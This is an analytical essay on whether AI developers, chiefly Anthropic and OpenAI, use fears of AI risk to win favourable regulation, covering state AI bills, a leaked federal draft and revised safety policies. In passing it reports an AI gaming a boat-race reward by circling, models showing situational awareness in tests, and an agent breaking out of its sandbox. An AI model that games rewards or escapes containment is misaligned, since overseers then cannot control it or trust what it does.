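In the essay as a16z published it, Andreessen also alleges that the terminology "recently changed" from "AI safety", used by people who feared that AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", used by people worried about social harms such as hate speech and misinformation. He adds that the original safety people disliked the change and had begun to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". If he were right, this would support a suspicion that a movement built on fear of extinction was now promoting concern about social harms instead.

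The dates count against his claim. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study extinction risk, traces "AI alignment" to the phrase "value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known believer that AI will kill everyone, adopted the term in 2015. The researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, and a newsletter and an online forum for researchers in the field adopted it in 2018. The phrase "value alignment" had also appeared in a little-cited 2002 conference paper.

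*When was the term AI alignment coined* gives differing accounts of the term's origin. It reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, first used the term in a 2014 paper about aligning superintelligence with human interests. It also reports that Russell, when asked in person, said he had not coined the name, but somebody at MIRI recalls that he suggested the word to them in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. Both may be true, since Russell could have suggested a word he had not invented. Either way, people who worried about superintelligence were calling their subject "alignment" about nine years before Andreessen wrote.

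AI safety advocates kept using "safety" after they adopted "alignment". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2016 a landmark paper appeared with "AI Safety" in its title and an annual review of "AI alignment" literature began on LessWrong. Some people preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover other ethical and security problems. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled Yudkowsky and others recommending "alignment" for that reason, and added that only people concerned with extinction risk seemed to prefer it. Another commenter, who taught the subject to undergraduates, preferred "safety" because newcomers understood it.

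Andreessen was right that the meaning of the words was drifting. Landau-Taylor, a critic who wants the movement to fail, describes the drift in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He says people with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety", so the people who feared extinction rebranded themselves as "AI alignment", and outsiders then took over that name too. Yudkowsky coined "notkilleveryoneism" in the hope that nobody else would want it. Landau-Taylor thinks the newcomers wanted the intellectual authority that the original group had built up.

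On this account, the group that rebranded still had the same fear and was trying to state it more clearly. The people who used "alignment" for hate speech and misinformation were largely different people, with their own reasons. Andreessen partly recognises this when he says that the original group was frustrated. To use the change of vocabulary as evidence of a bait-and-switch, a critic would have to find people who used "alignment" to win support for preventing extinction but meant to deliver speech rules instead.

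### A theory that fits almost any rule

Yandle's own examples show how easily the theory can be made to fit many cases. Once somebody explains it, he writes, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork. They are everywhere." In 1999 he applied the theory to the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. He counted corn growers as bootleggers because they cited global warming to defend a subsidy for ethanol fuel, and he put an Enron executive who sold solar power in much the same position. Shell looked like a convert when it left an alliance opposed to the protocol. He also included the European Union because it resisted a trading scheme that would have made compliance cheaper for the United States.

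*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several US administrations, calls bootlegger-and-Baptist coalitions "universal" and adds that they also form to resist deregulation. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* quotes Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, as writing that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze".

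If every successful regulation has bootleggers behind it, good laws as well as bad ones, then finding a bootlegger behind an AI bill is not evidence that the bill is bad. Shogren's smoke screen makes the theory even harder to use as an accusation, because a determined critic can treat the absence of a visible bootlegger as a sign that the bootlegger is well hidden.

Facts cited as evidence of bootlegger influence often have other explanations. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites a 2011 study that found little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and treats the survival of such ineffective laws as a sign of bootlegger influence. But many supporters of Sunday closing wanted to honour the Sabbath, and for them the law worked whether or not it reduced accidents. A reader who commented on Econlib (2014) was not convinced that a coalition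 explains why the law restricts selling alcohol and not drinking it, and suggested that a ban on sales may just be easier to enforce. Yandle had named ease of enforcement as a motive of regulators in his original article, so his own account contains an explanation of Sunday closing laws that does not require bootleggers.

The theory becomes testable again when a critic names a specific company and clause. A bootlegger should lose interest in a bill when legislators remove the part that burdens its rivals, even if the bill still does everything the Baptists wanted. It should also prefer a rule that requires the company's own methods to one that sets a result and lets competitors reach it more cheaply. If a company kept spending money to pass a bill after losing those advantages, the charge against it would be hard to support.

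## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable rules

Marc Andreessen's firm declined to say which big companies he meant. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, named Anthropic. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was accusing Anthropic of both a bad motive and great influence, and either charge could be true without the other.

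### Clark's essay and Amodei's statement

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had just published a talk he gave in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argues that people who turn on the light with AI find "true creatures", and that some people are spending heavily to convince them that they saw only clothes.

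Clark gives several reasons for his fear. For a decade, systems trained with more computing power have kept gaining abilities that surprised him. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning that it sometimes acts as though it knows it is an AI tool. AI systems already write some of the code for their successors. Developers also cannot reliably give a system the goal they intend. His example, which he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016 when both worked at OpenAI, is software that was meant to finish a boat race in a video game. It learned instead to drive the boat in endless circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points.

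Clark's policy advice is milder than his imagery. He wants people in AI to spend less time arguing for their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He invites the public to make demands of companies like his, such as "Force us to share economic data" if they are anxious about jobs, and suggests similar demands for data on mental health and child safety and for details about misaligned systems. Most of these demands are for disclosure, and they would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors.

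The sentence in Clark's essay that most helps Sacks is "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Clark then predicts that some crisis will come and says that advocates should have policy ideas and a transparency regime ready for it. He is planning to use a crisis, not to cause or exaggerate one, and people who sincerely expect a crisis also plan for its aftermath. Clark said this to a friendly audience and then published it, so it is poor evidence of a concealed strategy.

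According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

Anthropic replied formally on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed the company's government contracts and its praise for the president's AI plan. Amodei said Anthropic had opposed only one proposal in the administration's budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On start-ups, he pointed out that California's new law exempted any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version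 of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

The argument about customers holds for start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, but not for start-ups that train competing ones. Amodei also said almost nothing about fear, beyond a general commitment to "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

### Does Anthropic spread fear?

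Sacks's phrase combines four claims: Anthropic spreads fear, the fear produces laws, the laws burden its rivals more than Anthropic, and Anthropic intends this. The charge is correct only if all four are true. An observer who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole charge about a 24% chance.

Anthropic certainly spreads alarm. Clark says he is "deeply afraid" and wants to tell far more people why. But "fear-mongering" implies that the speaker is exaggerating or insincere. The 2016 article about the boat is evidence that Clark and Amodei are sincere, since they published it about four years before Anthropic existed and could profit from it.

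The complaint about exaggeration is stronger. In a note added after the talk, Clark says his policy ideas don't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware or only acting as if they were. In the talk, he calls the system that helps design its successor "increasingly self-aware" and says it will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed, though he grants that it does not do so today. His evidence is how AI systems behave in tests, which supports the note's cautious wording much better than the talk's claims. A critic can fairly call the talk's imagery overheated. The charge that such warnings also work as advertising is separate and has its own evidence.

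### Who wrote the state laws

Clark's essay cannot have caused the law that Sacks's allies most disliked, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed that law two weeks before the essay appeared. But Anthropic had already been warning about AI for years, so the better question is how much of the legislation came from the company.

Three bills matter most to this charge. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors included the campaign groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. In 2025 he introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener said that an expert panel convened by Newsom and co-led by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li helped shape SB 53, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act.

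Anthropic did more than endorse these bills, though it did not start any of them. In December 2026 Amodei answered a critic in a post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed in full in Chinese. He wrote that in 2024 he spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, drafted alternative structures for it and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also prepared an early draft, one of the inputs to SB 53, that was stronger than the final law.

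Even so, the charge in October 2025 that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the surge in state AI regulation was wrong. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills that year, many of them about deepfakes, chatbots or discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, which start-ups often complain about, came out of a debate about bias in which extinction risk played little part.

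The accusation fits 2026 better. Amodei writes in his December post that SB 53's passage allowed Anthropic to push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in Illinois, which he thinks has the strongest law in the country. The Illinois law requires outside safety audits, and *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed it too. In Massachusetts, Anthropic and two safety groups supported a bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules.

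Amodei may be overstating his part, since he was writing to a safety advocate who thought Anthropic had done too little and would have counted influence over state laws in its favour. But Anthropic cannot complain much when its opponents believe its claim to a leading role in six states.

### What the laws require

The terms of the laws determine whether they burden Anthropic's rivals. All three bills start with the computing power used to train a model and set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs reach. The bills differ more in their other terms.

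| | Money threshold | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (passed August 2024, vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, no release at unreasonable risk of catastrophe, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
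| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than $100 million spent on training computation | Safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk of catastrophe, incident reports within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as later amended | Annual revenue above $500 million | Close to SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Bruce Yandle's signs of regulatory capture were a required technology, stricter terms for new plants than for old ones, special reviews for newcomers, and exemptions for existing businesses. SB 53 has almost none of them. Each developer writes its own safety framework, nobody needs a licence, and the exemption goes to newcomers. The closest the law comes to a grandfather clause is requiring reports only on new or substantially changed models. This favours companies with models already on sale, but they replace their models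 so quickly that the advantage soon disappears.

The law does suit Anthropic in one respect. Complying required little extra from the company, because the law makes large developers publish the sort of safety policy that Anthropic had published voluntarily since 2023. Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was the first major company to release a plan for complying. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety policies, so SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals.

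The sums involved are also small. The invented compliance cost of $5 million a year, which is probably higher than the real cost, would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered. It would be about 0.07% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. The burden is uneven, but a 1% cost seldom drives a company out of business, and Yandle's theory applies only if rivals lose sales. Sacks could answer that the costs of many such state laws add up. They do, but a start-up below the revenue threshold in both California and New York has very few obligations under either law.

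SB 1047 is a better example for him. It would have made a developer responsible for modified versions of its model unless somebody spent more than $10 million on the modification. Meta had much more to fear from this than Anthropic, because Meta gave its models away for anyone to modify, while Anthropic sold access to models it kept on its own computers. The clause also had a safety reason, since a cheap modification can strip out a model's safeguards. So the clause would have benefited Anthropic, but that doesn't show that anyone wrote it for that purpose. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, an objection that someone trying to protect start-ups from regulation would be unlikely to make.

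### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's positions on the bills are the best available evidence of its intentions. In July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to rely more on making companies liable after a catastrophe than on enforcement before one. After the legislature made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

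These requests made the bill lighter for every developer. According to Amodei's later account, all the big companies hated the bill, and Anthropic tried to find a version that at least one of them would tolerate. He also says an investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill altogether. Amodei has a stake in how these events are seen, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did all criticise SB 1047 in public, and gave no sign that they expected it to protect them from competition.

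In June 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it the following month. Also in June, Clark said that Anthropic had no official position on the RAISE Act but worried that large fines for technical mistakes would endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had designed the bill not to cover small companies. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have had no reason to raise Clark's concern, except for show. Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it that December.

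Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days after legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. It already did a lot of safety testing, so audits ought to have been easier for it than for most of its rivals. A company that backed the bill to gain an advantage over rivals would have lost interest without that requirement. The endorsement is imperfect evidence against the charge, however, because audits would have cost Anthropic money too. In 2026 it supported the Illinois law, which included outside audits.

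By then Anthropic was asking for more at the federal level. On 10 June 2026 it called for independent testing and urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published that month, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

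The spending test deserves more suspicion than it has received. SB 53 largely spares a company with huge investments and no sales, but Anthropic's framework would not. Several well-financed laboratories fit that description, and they are the start-ups most likely to challenge Anthropic. But a model is no less dangerous because its developer has no sales yet, so a sincere advocate would close the same gap.

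### The withdrawal of June 2026

Two days after Anthropic's proposal, the government used its power against Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had launched the models only days before. It shut off access altogether because restricting the models by nationality alone was so difficult, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

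The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that none were required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and access returned after about two weeks, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

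The episode shows that Anthropic had not captured the Commerce Department in June 2026, as its defenders can point out. But Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy, and it could have pursued one that failed. The episode is better evidence that such a strategy would be risky. A company that tells officials its products may be dangerous gives them a reason to restrict those products, and the company with the most capable models is the obvious first target. In his December post, Amodei attributes some of the hostility from parts of the government to Anthropic's campaign for regulation.

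The order also gave Anthropic a new and legitimate interest in how the government blocks models. Anthropic later argued that any block should follow a fair and transparent process.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

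Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which representatives of both parties had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But he thinks the draft's weaknesses outweigh these strengths, and that most of the weaknesses are convenient for Anthropic.

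| Provision in the draft | What Anthropic would gain | Would its large rivals gain too? |
|---|---|---|
| A court must approve any block and need not defer to Commerce or the evaluator | Protection from sudden orders | Yes |
| Evaluators certify themselves, and the developer may pay them | Cheaper and probably gentler audits | Yes |
| Federal law overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | One set of rules, and no blocks by states over catastrophic risk | Yes |
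| Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model | No stricter rules unless Congress acts again | Yes |

The last column weakens Sacks's version of the charge. A company trying to hold back its competitors would want demanding audits that only it could pass. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that under the draft, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

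The draft would still have served the regulated firms, so it fits regulatory capture in the broader sense. But Sacks complained that Anthropic was promoting too much regulation, which is nearly the opposite of the safety groups' complaint that it was promoting too little. Evidence that Anthropic wrote a weak bill therefore does not support his charge.

The leak also exposed some inconsistencies. Amodei's June essay used aircraft certification as its template, which keeps an aircraft grounded until its maker satisfies the agency, but the draft let a company keep selling an AI model until the government satisfied a judge. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable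 and Troubling*, quotes this and replies that the draft did not offer such a standard. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws to match the public framework better, which amounts to admitting that the private text went further.

Anthropic's accounts of the draft don't quite agree either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico in October that the bill represented the company's framework and that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In December Amodei wrote that the text was not even a first draft of a full package, and that he had not read it because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. Both accounts can be literally true, since a company may endorse policies without putting much work into the text. But lawmakers who received the bill had reason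 to think it showed what Anthropic would accept. In the same post Amodei maintained that Anthropic had advocated the same things in every setting, but he contradicted this by conceding that the draft overrode state law too broadly.

He argues for involving courts because, he writes, agencies with unlimited power to block a product often develop no disciplined procedure and end up more lenient than agencies that must justify their decisions. He names no agency, so the claim is hard to check. Mowshowitz objects that some AI accidents would be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. A law could satisfy both men by allowing a short emergency block followed by quick review in court. Anthropic's draft apparently did not allow this, and it required the court to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode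 pointed out that it did not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim reads the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that the executive branch had targeted. The dates fit that reading. But according to Cimino, the draft left in place the export controls that Commerce had used in June. If Cimino is right, the draft would not have stopped Commerce from using them again, which counts against Hashim's reading.

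Anthropic had enough influence that its objections mattered. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report in late October that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on advanced AI on hold. The headline is evidence of Anthropic's influence but not of its motive, because it doesn't specify whether the company wanted the bill stronger or weaker.

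Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders say sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge them by their actions. Amodei replied in December by promising to support all five principles of his November essay, with federal law mostly setting a minimum that states could exceed. Bullock's standard is a good one, and it will be easy to apply when a bill with those terms reaches a vote.

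### Accusers with interests, and the case of chips

The December post drew new accusations. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported nearly 1.9 million views and said critics mainly asked why the head of a private AI company should design American law. One user, Alexey Fateev, wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who may develop AI. Others said his real target was open-source models that threaten Anthropic's business, and also brought up Nvidia.

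The complaint about private lawmaking does not depend on Amodei's motives, and people who want regulation share it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative *National Review*, says Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

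The accusers also have interests, though this does not make them wrong about Anthropic. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and start-up investors generally do better under light rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, and that spring it took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington required licences for one of them.

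The charge against Anthropic looks strongest on chip controls, although Sacks did not mention them in his post. Anthropic has consistently supported strict controls. It called them crucial in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Amodei defended them in his October statement, and its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, submitted a statement on competition with China to a Senate subcommittee that December, published as Chhabra (2025), *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chinese laboratories give away capable models that customers can run instead of paying Anthropic, and they need advanced chips to train better ones. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are also available to American buyers such as Anthropic. Unlike SB 53, the controls greatly hinder some of Anthropic's competitors and hardly hinder Anthropic.

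Amodei says instead that selling the chips would help the Chinese Communist Party win the race to build the most capable AI. Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, whom he cites, reached the same view and have no AI company to protect. He also says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, though he gives no figure. A company interested only in profit would have supported the chip controls and continued selling to those companies.

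## Companies that asked for rules and then resisted them

Anthropic's position on chip controls has stayed the same for years, but other positions in the industry have changed considerably. OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic have each called for restraint on AI and then acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with what they said. They published many of the relevant documents themselves, with dates, so this charge is better supported than most of the others.

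An inconsistency can still mean several things. It is a reversal if the speaker abandons a position when nothing relevant has changed. If circumstances have changed, the speaker's old beliefs may now support a different policy. A speaker may also support regulation in general but oppose the particular bills that come up. Opposing one bill doesn't disprove that claim, since the bill may be bad, but the claim becomes harder to believe with each bill the speaker opposes.

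### Altman asks for licences

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called AI regulation "essential" and said that companies should have to test powerful models before release, using outsiders as well as their own staff, and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. That wording left him a lot of room, because a company that registers a model tells the government about it, while a company that needs a licence has to wait for permission. In his spoken testimony he went further, proposing a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away.

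Eight days later, in London, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days. In June, *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials, in which the company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category that carried heavy duties under the draft. The version that the European Parliament adopted that month did not automatically classify such systems as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for this, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the result.

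Critics took this as proof that Altman was asking for rules in Washington while fighting them in Brussels. OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, eight months before the testimony, so it is a poor example of a reversal. The two positions are also compatible, though only barely, because someone can want licences for models more powerful than any yet built and still think that GPT-3 needs none. This is another case of a company that favours regulation but dislikes the rules being proposed.

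### OpenAI on state and federal law

OpenAI also opposed the next bill, California's SB 1047. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, arguing that Congress should handle the safety of frontier models and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision.

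Kwon's argument could have been sincere, since Altman had addressed his request to the federal government in 2023 and a company can reasonably prefer one national law to many state ones. But a company that holds this view should work for a national law. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the 2023 hearing, published a framework that September with a licensing body much like the one Altman had described. OpenAI did not visibly campaign for it. In July 2024 the company did endorse a Senate bill to give the federal AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but the institute's standards would have been voluntary.

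In March 2025, OpenAI further undermined Kwon's argument when it responded to the White House's request for suggestions for its AI plan. It proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from state AI laws through pre-emption, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had wanted California to leave regulation to Congress, but now it wanted states to make way for an arrangement that companies could decline to join.

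On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Fortune (2025) reports that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and describes the testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. This is the clearest reversal in OpenAI's record, because Altman had himself proposed government approval before release in 2023, in the form of a licence to release a model.

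Altman cited competition with China, a reason that was partly new because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had surprised American developers that January with a cheap and capable model. But he had already considered foreign competitors in 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to maintain US leadership and suggested that governments work out how to apply licensing "on a global scale". He had also tied the case for licences to the capability of the models, which had grown a great deal by 2025. Anyone who still believed the 2023 argument would have found it stronger by then, and would have needed to explain why competition now outweighed it.

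### The proposal of November 2026

OpenAI's public position has since moved back towards restraint. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, it called for international standards with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. The same document includes "building an automated AI researcher" as part of the company's first goal.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before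 passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could revoke a licence, but this time he and Brockman have so far only invited competitors to agree.

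Events since May 2025 do provide a reason for the change. OpenAI says that in September an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company then suspended the training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". According to Constantin, the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. If the account of the pause is accurate, OpenAI gave something up for its position this time, which it had not done when Altman testified in 2023. The proposal therefore looks more like a response to changed circumstances than the 2025 testimony does. But nobody has written down a specific limit, and OpenAI's support for one can't be tested until a legislature or a group of companies proposes a number.

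Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates). It has campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money as a private citizen, and he could want limits agreed between companies or set by Congress while opposing state laws. Still, a voter who read only the November post would not guess that he had funded a group opposing Bores.

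### Musk and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Musk was its most famous signatory.

Elon Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter appeared on 22 March. The letter identified him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. He announced xAI in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

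Musk said in July that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well instead. He also said that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted his view on record. His explanation is less convincing because he founded the company before the pause had failed, so changed circumstances cannot account for the difference between the letter and his conduct. "Reversal" isn't quite the right word, because he had not acted on the letter before then.

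xAI had no model in March 2023, and by its own account the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so it didn't literally break the terms of the pause letter Musk signed. But this strengthens the suspicion of opportunism, because a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and given a newcomer six months to catch up. Of the cases here, this one is closest to Bruce Yandle's bootleggers.

Some evidence suggests that Musk's warnings were sincere. He had been warning about AI since 2014, when he had no company like xAI to protect. In August 2024, when xAI was a serious developer, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill that same week. Musk most likely believed the warning and also wanted to win. Whatever he believed, he should have told readers of the letter about xAI.

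It is a complaint about Musk, however. Other early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who had no competing laboratory to launch.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The main charge of inconsistency against Anthropic concerns a promise about its own conduct. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, arranged in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling outpaces safety.

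Anthropic has revised the policy many times. Its version history and changelogs make it possible to follow the commitments through the main changes.

| Version | Change to the commitments | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready; define the tests for each level before training models that reach the level below | Makes safeguards a condition of progress and gives competitors an example |
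| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three; the promise to define the next level's tests disappears | Three months encouraged frequent testing over thorough testing; no reason for the dropped promise |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The changelog acknowledges the dropped promise | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger at this level |
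| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to delay depends on what competitors do; public goals and regular risk reports are new | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit | Clarifies what was already true |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Not stated |

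Some of these changes are routine. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, a fault that a company interested only in publicity would keep to itself. Other changes look worse. In the first version, Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it dropped this promise from later versions without noting the removal in the changelog. It relaxed the standard on insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, even if the new standard is sensible.

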